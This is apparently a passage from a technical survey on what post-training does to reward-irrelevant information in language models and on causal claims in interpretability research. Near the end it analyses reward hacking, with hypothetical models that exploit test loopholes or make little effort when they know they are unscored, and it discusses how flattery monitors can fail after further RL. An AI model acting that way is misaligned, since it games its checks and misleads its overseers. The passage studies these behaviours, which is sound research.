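Two belief states are equivalent for this reward if they give A, B and C the same probabilities. Any difference between two such states is reward-null: it matters for predicting the stream but not for earning the reward. Some reward-null differences, such as whether capitals are currently more common, affect the next token, while others affect only later tokens. For example, suppose one reader thinks the capitals state and the small-letters state are equally likely, while another is sure of the mixed state. Both give a capital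 a 50% probability. If one appears, the first reader raises the probability of another capital to about 81%, while the second keeps it at 50%.

### Decoding, use and variance

Li and colleagues distinguished three outcomes by measuring, for each trained model, whether a linear probe could recover the reward-null information, whether the model's decisions responded to it, and how much of the variation in the activations it accounted for.

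| Outcome | Recoverable by a probe | Affects decisions | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | No | No | Falls |
| Rerouted | Yes | Much less than before | May change |
| Rescaled | Yes | Yes | Falls |

Decodability alone can't distinguish the last two outcomes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) mentions a parallel from human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from activity in many brain areas, but activity in only some of them predicts how people categorise it.

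To measure whether the model uses the nuisance part of the hidden state, the researchers built pairs of histories with the same letters but different cases, such as "AabB" and "aAbb". The two parts of the hidden state are independent, so both histories imply the same probabilities for A, B and C, and any difference between the model's responses is an effect of the nuisance part. An edit to an ordinary prompt has to be compared with a harmless rewording, but this edit doesn't. The test also doesn't require a probe, so it can't fail because a probe used the wrong direction in the activations.

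Two histories belong to the same group if the model gives every answer the same probability after both. Li and colleagues call this grouping the model's causal quotient. In mathematics, a quotient is what remains when equivalent things count as one. The reward defines a coarser grouping, in which "AabB" and "aAbb" belong together. A model can earn the full reward with this grouping or a finer one, so the reward alone doesn't determine which grouping training produces.

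### Why less variance doesn't mean less information

Let x be the activations at some layer and g the rest of the network. Multiply x by any invertible matrix G, and have the next step multiply by its inverse before continuing. The output is

g(G⁻¹(Gx)) = g(x)

The model's behaviour hasn't changed, and a linear probe can undo the multiplication by G just as easily. But the variance along each direction can now be almost anything. If G shrinks one direction to a tenth of its size, the variance along it falls to a hundredth of what it was.

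Li and colleagues shrank the reward-null directions in a trained network to a tenth of their original size and corrected for it in the next step. The share of variance along these directions fell by a factor of 20 to 100, while the probe's accuracy and the effect of swapping activations stayed the same. Ordinary training often had a similar result. The share fell below a tenth of its original value in 172 runs, and in 153 of these the information remained at least 90% as decodable as before.

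A fall in the variance of a model's activations is weak evidence that it has lost knowledge. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, report that RLVR compresses activations into fewer directions, and associate this with less varied outputs. The compression may well accompany a change in behaviour, but it can't show that the model has forgotten anything, because low-variance directions can matter a lot. In one of their tests on pretrained models, removing the ten directions with the most variance from OLMo-2-7B lowered its accuracy on science questions only from 97.0% to 96.6%, while keeping only those ten lowered it to 15.5%.

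*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler case, in which a network had learned to compute two features of its input perfectly. The easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in a late layer and the hard one for about 5%, although the network used both in the same way.

With some probes, such a difference would look like lost information. Many researchers fit probes with a penalty on large weights, which makes faint signals harder to read. When Li and colleagues shrank the reward-null part of an artificial representation to 3% of its size, an ordinary probe still explained 95% of the variation in the underlying beliefs, but a penalised one explained only 14%.

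Low variance makes the nuisance part harder to recover in practice. Li and colleagues froze each trained network and fitted a new output layer to predict it. This took 154 to 244 steps on the original model, but 2,000 steps were not enough on models trained by SFT, even though the information was still there.

### Why a KL anchor preserves ties

With a KL anchor, the ideal model is the reference model with each output's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled. For two outputs to the same prompt, dividing one probability by the other cancels the rescaling:

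π∗(y₁|x) / π∗(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] · exp((r₁ − r₂)/β)

If the rewards are equal, the last factor is 1 and the ratio is the same as in the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives "B" a probability of 30% and "b" 10%, and both earn a reward of 1 while all other answers earn 0. The probabilities become about 62% and 21% with β = 0.5, and 75% and 25% with β = 0.1. "B" remains three times as likely as "b" for any β above zero.

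The anchored model must therefore keep using some information that the reward ignores. If the reference model makes "B" more likely after a run of capitals and "b" more likely after a run of lowercase letters, the ideal anchored model does too. The anchored model can ignore only those differences in the input that don't change the reference model's next-token probabilities.

The same property can be unwelcome, because a correct answer that the reference model rarely gives stays rare relative to other correct answers, however weak the KL penalty. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point this out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* and propose changing the reward to make rare correct answers more likely.

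SFT has no such protection, because the author of the training data chooses among the equally good answers. If the example answers always use capitals, the model that imitates them best also uses capitals, whatever the history. Examples that followed the base model's preferences would train the model to keep those preferences.

In RL without an anchor, the reward does not determine how the model divides probability among correct answers. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove that when every correct answer earns the same reward, any division is optimal, from an even split to a single answer every time. The division the model learns then depends on how training proceeds.

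### What training did to the nuisance information

The table gives results for transformers in the main world. Every figure is relative to the pretrained model, so 1 means no change. "Next-token" information affects the next token, and "later-token" information affects only the tokens after it. The figures for use and variance cover both kinds together.

| Training | Next-token information decodable | Later-token information decodable | Use | Variance share |
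|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored RL, β = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Anchored RL or DPO, β = 0.04 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.85–0.92 | 0.78–0.92 | 0.13–0.18 |
| RL without an anchor | 0.97 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.53–0.67 | 0.07–0.10 |
| SFT | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| SFT, long training with weight decay | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| Anchored RL, β = 0.04, long training with weight decay | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.32 |

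After SFT, a probe could recover the next-token information almost as well as before (0.98), but the model's decisions had nearly stopped responding to the nuisance part (0.15). Someone using only the probe would have missed this change, but without the probe they might have concluded that the model had forgotten the information.

Reward alone can't explain the loss of use. Anchored RL with β = 1 and SFT reached nearly the same average reward (0.691 and 0.693), yet use stayed at 1.00 under anchored RL and fell to 0.15 under SFT. The two methods differ in who chooses among tied answers, but SFT also moved the model much further from its starting point. Li and colleagues controlled for distance only within RL, by comparing anchored and unanchored runs that had moved equally far from the reference model. The unanchored runs had lost more of the reference model's preferences between tied answers.

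With GRPO, the model went from losing these preferences to keeping them somewhere between β = 0.003 and β = 0.02. DeepSeek's published recipes fall on both sides of this range, with 0.04 for DeepSeekMath and 0.001 for R1. Li and colleagues write that most current recipes use no penalty, although *Ring-Zero* (2026), which scaled RL to a trillion parameters, reports that removing it made the reward crash. The threshold comes from one-token answers in a toy world and may be quite different for long answers.

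Without an anchor, the small transformers settled on one case for each letter and chose it after almost every history. Measured use is nonetheless 0.53 to 0.67, because the log-odds still responded to the history. That response seldom changed the answer, because the models' constant preference for one case was about 100 to 1 or more. The boundary between rerouting and rescaling is therefore partly a matter of degree.

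This collapse came from sharing weights between histories. An update that makes capitals more likely after one history also makes them more likely after others, and a slight imbalance grows while the reward is still improving. Training only the output layer eliminated the collapse. It still occurred with exact average updates in place of sampled answers, so it didn't depend on random sampling.

It also didn't depend much on the random seed for RL. The researchers repeated the unanchored training with eight seeds for each of three pretrained models and two algorithms, and all 48 runs collapsed. For 17 of the 18 combinations of model, algorithm and letter, all eight seeds settled on the same case. In two other worlds, where the outcome was less predictable, results were similar across runs from the same pretrained model but differed between pretrained models. Repeating only the RL stage would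 therefore have made the outcome look more certain than it was.

In other settings, chance can still decide which of two equally rewarded sets of responses survives, even with an anchor. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) trained a toy model with 300 possible responses, using β = 0.01 or 0.05 and giving two sets of correct responses the same reward. In 832 of 900 runs, one set became so rare that a group of samples would contain fewer than one example of it on average, and it recovered within 200 updates in only 2.6% of those runs. The toy model had a separate parameter for each response. According to the theory in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, the anchor's pull on a vanished answer is extremely weak in such a model and much stronger when histories share weights, which may explain why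 the two studies disagree.

### When information really disappears

To erase the information, Li and colleagues had to train for 50,000 steps, instead of 5,000, and use strong weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step. With SFT, the decodability of the later-token information fell from 0.69 at 10,000 steps to 0.30 at 30,000 and 0.001 at 50,000, while that of the next-token information was still 0.90. Anchored RL kept 0.64 of the later-token information under the same conditions. These long runs used a single seed, so their figures are less certain than the others.

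A probe fitted before fine-tuning can make information look erased when it is not. With β = 0.04, the directions that encoded the nuisance information rotated by 20 to 77 degrees. A probe fitted to the pretrained model then failed, but a new probe showed that the information was intact. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) likewise found in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* that the accuracy of fixed and refitted probes changed differently over the post-training of OLMo models.

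Information that the reward ignores may also be needed to earn later rewards. Suppose the task part and the nuisance part are each 0 or 1, and each token shows only whether they are equal. A reader who knows the nuisance part but not the task part can only guess now. The next token will reveal the task part only if the reader still remembers the nuisance part.

Li and colleagues tested a more complicated version of this world with a recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of its input. They swapped the nuisance part of the summary between paired histories and measured how later predictions changed. The network kept using the nuisance part after every kind of training when the task depended on it. When the two were independent, SFT reduced its use of the later-token information to about 1% of the original level, although more than half of that information was still decodable.

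### From toy worlds to language models

Li and colleagues also gave three pairs of base and post-trained Qwen models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, long streams of tokens from artificial worlds the models had never seen. The belief states could be decoded about as well after post-training as before, but the later layers' effective rank, a measure of how many directions carry the variance, fell by 12% to 19%. Here again, compression occurred without a matching loss of information. The experiment isn't a strict test of reward-null information, because nobody knows how the rewards used in post-training relate to these streams.

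In a second experiment, the researchers controlled the reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on a stream of six letters in three pairs, and rewarded the model for naming either letter of the right pair. With β of at least 0.3, the model's preferences within pairs first grew stronger than the base model's, then returned to the base model's level within 1,000 steps. With β = 0.04, they became six to nine times as strong in log-odds, and the one run that continued took between 4,000 and 10,000 steps to return. Stopping earlier would have left the model without the protection that the formula predicts.

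Without an anchor, the language models' preferences became ten to twenty times as strong and stayed that way. If the base model preferred one letter by 60 to 40, a tenfold increase in log-odds would make it choose that letter 98% of the time. Li and colleagues had predicted this sharpening before their experiments, but the small transformers did the opposite and largely stopped adapting their choice to the history. The researchers can't yet explain the difference.

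The small worlds are therefore more useful for some claims than for others. A single network of any size that works perfectly with little variance refutes the inference from compression to loss. The anchor's protection of ties is a mathematical fact about the optimum, so it applies equally to large models, although only experiments can show whether training reaches that optimum. But the main world gave the wrong direction for unanchored RL in Qwen, so its predictions about what training does when the reward leaves a choice open shouldn't be applied to large models without a test. All of these experiments also use single-token decisions that don't affect what the model sees next, unlike an agent's actions or the steps in a long chain of reasoning.

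Evidence from more ordinary tasks suggests that the anchor's protection can leave a model solving fewer problems. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) used problems with several correct answers and measured the probability that two correct responses to the same problem differ. RLVR lowered this probability in 14 of 15 comparisons with Qwen2.5-3B. They then tested KL anchors of various strengths on Qwen2.5-0.5B. On a planning task, β = 0.3 kept the probability at 0.93, close to the untrained model's 0.91, and the model solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts. On an algebra task, the model solved only 20.7% with the same anchor, compared with 81.6% with a method that rehearsed stored solutions instead.

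The gap between what a model represents and what it uses also appears in judgements about real text. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested whether six open base models and their post-trained versions could tell if German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes distinguished the two well, but the models' answers did not, and post-training made the answers worse on average. Probes also did very well at identifying whether negated statements were true, but on this task post-training improved the answers of several models that had not been using the information. Two of the models had checkpoints from each stage of post-training, and in both, the change on the authorship task occurred during SFT, before any preference training or RL.

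## What experiments on a model's internals can and cannot identify

A probe can recover information that a model hardly uses, as happened after SFT in the artificial worlds, so a successful probe supports a weaker claim than a successful edit. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims about a model's internals into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Associational claims describe what occurs together, interventional claims describe what happens when someone makes a change, and counterfactual claims describe what would have happened in one particular case if something had been different. Their main example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request.

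| Level | Experiment | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Train a probe to predict refusals from one layer's activations | A probe can decode refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Replace the layer's activations and count refusals | This edit changes the refusal rate on these prompts | This layer is the mechanism of refusal |
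| Counterfactual | Take one harmful prompt that the model answered and find an edit that would have made it refuse | This edit would have led to a refusal in this case | The same edit would work on other prompts |

Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at the next. For example, an earlier layer may detect violent words and pass this information both to the probed layer and to another component that triggers the refusal. The probe would then predict refusals well, but editing the probed layer wouldn't change whether the model refuses.

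An average effect also doesn't determine how individual responses changed. Suppose an edit raises the refusal rate from 40% to 60%. It may have turned 20% of all responses from answers into refusals and left the rest alone, or turned 40% from answers into refusals and 20% from refusals into answers. A researcher can find out whether the edit changes the response to a given prompt by running the prompt with and without the edit, using the same random numbers for sampling.

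Joshi and colleagues argue that a counterfactual claim also needs a causal model that specifies what stays fixed. This matters most for questions about concepts, such as whether a language model would have refused a request if it had recognised the request as dangerous. Many different edits could count as making the language model recognise the danger, and some might lead it to refuse while others might not.

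### Many circuits for one behaviour

Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of explanations that we cannot distinguish using the available evidence. They compare it to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at the filings or weighing them does not reveal the difference, but a magnet does. Evidence establishes a claim only if the claim holds under every explanation in the class. A new kind of experiment can make the class smaller.

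Many explanations of a model's behaviour are circuits, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as graphs showing how components affect one another. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network small enough that they could check every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler logical steps compute XOR, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

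The researchers ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 gave the right answer every time. These circuits each had an average of about 536 consistent ways to assign logical steps to their neurons, or roughly 45,500 explanations in total. Interventions on the network also supported more than one explanation. The researchers swapped activations between inputs and looked for neurons that behaved like the intermediate steps of two candidate algorithms. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

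Larger networks had many more circuit interpretations. The median rose from 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number. These counts may exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits count as different even if they share most of their connections. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may behave differently from toy networks, though they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that recognised handwritten digits.

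A circuit that reproduces an RL-trained model's flattery may be one of many that do. Disabling it in the full model would show whether the model can flatter users without it, which would rule out some of the alternatives.

### A mapping that can fit any algorithm

Swapping activations between inputs requires a mapping from the network's activations to the variables of the proposed algorithm. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) notes that whether a network implements an algorithm always depends on this mapping. Its method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns a mapping by gradient descent, looking for a part of the activations that, when swapped between two inputs, changes the output as the algorithm predicts.

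*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm fits any network that solves the same task. The main assumptions are that each layer's activations still determine the original input and that, for every possible output, some setting of the activations produces it. A complex mapping can then recover the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer, and select activations that make the network give that answer, even if the network itself doesn't follow the algorithm.

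They also tested this on networks that could not do the task. In a typical problem, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name Juana as the recipient. Flexible mappings matched an algorithm for this task perfectly in untrained Pythia language models with random weights.

The mappings failed, however, on names that had not been used to fit them, so testing on new names would have exposed these false matches. Restricting the search to linear mappings also helped, since their success followed the model's performance more closely during training. But this restriction assumes that the model represents the relevant information linearly, and even linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

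### Activations that never occur naturally

An edit can also change a model's behaviour by putting the network into a state that no ordinary input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, including two at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1). Each coordinate has a value that occurs naturally, but the combination does not, because (1, 1) is about 1.41 from the origin and so outside the circle.

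Grant and colleagues found that three popular kinds of edit moved activations away from their natural distribution. This shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it is misleading if it switches on a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, because the edit can then produce the expected answer through that pathway instead of the one the model normally uses.

To find out how often this happens, researchers need a network whose hidden pathways they know. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added such pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models' ordinary answers did not change. In one task, an edit was meant to make the model continue a sentence about a king with "she" instead of "he".

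DAS often found the planted pathways. When these pathways caused unusual activity in individual neurons, they contributed more than half of the shift towards the new answer in 81–100% of DAS's successful edits on the pronoun task. Two common measures of how far an edited activation lies from natural ones were worse than chance at identifying which successful edits were misleading.

Liu and Chen had more success with a test that forces later neurons back into their normal range and measures how much of the effect remains. The test became unreliable when each neuron stayed within its normal range but the combination of their values was unusual.

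In the original GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on unusual activity in individual neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task when DAS had to avoid the direction that normally controls the answer. Such edits may therefore be rare in ordinary use, but a search that optimises for success can find them. The test could also have missed pathways that depend on unusual combinations of activity across neurons.

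*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags activations that lie far from their usual range and classes them as misleading if they also have a large effect. But a genuine mechanism would also have a large effect, and Liu and Chen's results suggest that distance from the usual range is a poor guide to whether an activation is misleading. The risk of misleading results may be greater when activations from an RL-trained model are patched into its base model, because the base model may never produce such activations itself.

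Edits that disable a component can mislead in the opposite direction, by making an important component seem unimportant. Suppose one attention head produces most of a model's flattery, but another head takes over when the first is disabled. Disabling the first head would then barely reduce flattery. McGrath and colleagues called this self-repair the hydra effect in 2023. Holding later components at their pre-edit values would reveal the first head's normal contribution, because the backup head could not respond.

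### Two audits of published claims

Each of these problems breaks an identification assumption, a condition that has to hold for the evidence to support the causal claim. Lin and Liu (2026) list three such assumptions for activation patching: the circuit includes every relevant pathway, the edit doesn't activate a dormant pathway, and the outcome measure captures the behaviour of interest. They argue that researchers often report a validation score, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's answers, when they should state these assumptions instead. All 85 XOR circuits had perfect scores, so researchers can't use such a score to tell which circuit the network uses.

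Lin and Liu first audited ten well-known papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without distinguishing the two, three did so in part, and the other two were about the failings of such scores. None included a full test that could have refuted its assumptions.

Two people then coded another set of records covering 30 papers. They again found no dedicated sections. Either 19 or 26 of the papers used a validation score in place of the assumptions, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements.

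Lin and Liu propose that authors who use causal language should:

- say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim
- name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause
- list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each
- test each core assumption, show how much the result depends on it, or say what finding would count against it
- explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

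They borrow this practice from economics, where researchers routinely debate causal claims by examining the stated assumptions.

The larger audit is weak evidence about what papers disclose. The coders had only titles, abstracts and basic details, not the main text, so they were almost bound to find, as they did, that none of the 30 papers had a section on assumptions. They also often disagreed about whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The audit of ten papers did examine the main text, but it had a single coder, and Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately rather than at random.

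Joshi and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to compare the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of the claims that Claude could score, the wording suggested a stronger claim than the method supported. When seven language models repeated the classification under fixed instructions, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%.

Much depends on how one reads a few common verbs. The instructions treated "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors treats it as a claim about association. The researchers stress that the study measures how readers might understand the wording, and does not show that the findings are wrong.

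### "This feature mediates the change"

The same levels help clarify claims about RL-trained models. For instance, if a model flatters users more often after RL, a researcher might claim that a particular feature mediates the change. Finding that the feature is more active after RL shows only an association.

Steering a feature, as Du and colleagues did, shows only that the feature can produce the behaviour. To test whether it is a mediator, a researcher must patch the feature from each checkpoint into the other. Patching other features of similar size would show whether the effect is specific to this one. If activations in later layers stay within their normal range, the patch is less likely to be working through a hidden pathway. If the feature passes all these tests, the researcher can call it a mediator on the prompts tested, but calling it the only mediator would require ruling out alternatives,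 including backup mechanisms.

### "The reward created this feature"

No experiment on the finished model can establish that a particular reward created a feature, because the same feature could have come from pretraining, SFT or another reward. Only repeated RL runs with and without the reward can show whether it makes the feature more common. The researcher also needs to show that the feature was absent before RL, and failing to find it with the earlier model's sparse autoencoder is weak evidence of that. Lin and Liu cite work by Leask and co-workers in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. A feature can therefore seem new because the earlier autoencoder's dictionary was too small to include it. Du and colleagues tracked features with one fixed dictionary and found that they grew stronger during RL, which doesn't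 show that RL created them.

A claim about one finished model may remain uncertain even after many training runs. Suppose the feature appears in 90% of runs with the reward and 30% of runs without it, so the reward raises its probability by 60 percentage points. If a model trained with the reward has the feature, the probability that it would have lacked the feature without the reward is between 67% and 78%. In every 100 runs with the reward, the feature must depend on the reward in at least 90 − 30 = 60 runs, and can depend on it in at most 70, because only 70 would lack the feature without the reward. Dividing 60 and 70 by the 90 runs that have the feature gives the two limits, and more runs of the same kind would not narrow the range between them.

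### "The model wants reward"

Saying that a model wants reward means predicting that it will choose whatever it expects to score highest, even when this conflicts with the task. Ordinary training gives little evidence for or against this, because different motives can produce the same answers. The table shows how three simplified models might behave on programming tasks.

| What drives the model | Sound tests | Tests with an obvious loophole | No scoring, and the model knows it |
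|---|---|---|---|
| Solving the user's problem | Correct code | Correct code | Correct code |
| Getting a high score | Correct code | Uses the loophole | May make little effort |
| Habits that earned reward | Correct code | Uses the loophole if it has learned the trick | Correct code |

If training includes only sound tests, all three models get full marks. The average reward for a prompt x is

E[r] = Σ π(y|x) · r(x,y)

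where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. The formula depends on how likely the model is to write each output, and contains nothing about why. Two models with the same output probabilities on every training prompt therefore earn the same average reward, whatever their motives. A KL anchor doesn't separate them either, because the penalty also depends only on output probabilities. The starting model and the learning algorithm may still make one motive more likely to develop than another, but the reward gives no reason to prefer it.

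Philosophers call this underdetermination, where incompatible explanations fit all the available evidence equally well. Observing the model on more training tasks of the same kind would not help. Researchers need situations where the motives predict different choices. For example, they can vary what the model believes will be scored while keeping the user's request the same. The attempt to test Olmo 3 with documents about its grader took this approach, but it could not show whether the documents had changed the beliefs the model acts on.

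Cheating during training is only partial evidence that a model has a general aim of getting reward. A model that exploits a faulty checker is evidently not just trying to solve the user's problem, but it may only have learned a collection of tricks. If it also exploited unfamiliar loopholes, that would favour a general aim, especially if it stopped when told that exploiting them would lower the score.

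Suppose researchers found a feature that tracked the expected score of each option, and raising it for one option made the model choose that option on many unrelated tasks. This would be further evidence that expected score guides the model's choices. But the model might still be seeking the grader's approval, which usually accompanies a high score, so the researchers would also need to test cases where the grader approves of an answer that scores badly. Each such test rules out some explanations in the equivalence class, but others may remain that nobody has thought to test.

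### Useful explanations that may not be unique

Many researchers do not need a unique explanation. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and co-workers argued in 2025 that interpretability researchers should judge methods by their performance on carefully chosen practical tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that an explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict or control a model. They note that supporters of DAS gave a similar answer to the objection that the method can activate dormant pathways. If adding a direction to a model's activations reliably halves its flattery, a developer can use it even if ten other directions would work as well. The test in which activation-reading tools failed to improve predictions about prompt edits applied the same practical standard, so researchers did not have to agree on the model's true mechanism to run it.

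Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task matters only if it carries over to the situation the developer cares about. Suppose a monitor detects flattery using a feature that responds equally to compliments and exclamation marks. If flattering answers in the test set nearly always contain exclamation marks, nobody can tell from the monitor's accuracy which of the two it relies on. The monitor could then stop detecting flattery if a later round of RL leads the model to use fewer exclamation marks. Joshi and colleagues cite probes built on sparse autoencoders, which have failed when the data changed.

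The two positions are closer than they seem, because how much a researcher has to identify depends on the intended use. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a classifier can work with any representation that keeps the two classes linearly separable, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual directions that carry it. They also accept that extensive testing under varied conditions provides some protection, and that nobody has yet shown their approach can predict failures in advance. In the flattery example, the developer could test the monitor on compliments without exclamation marks and on exclamation marks without compliments, and repeat both tests after every new round of RL.
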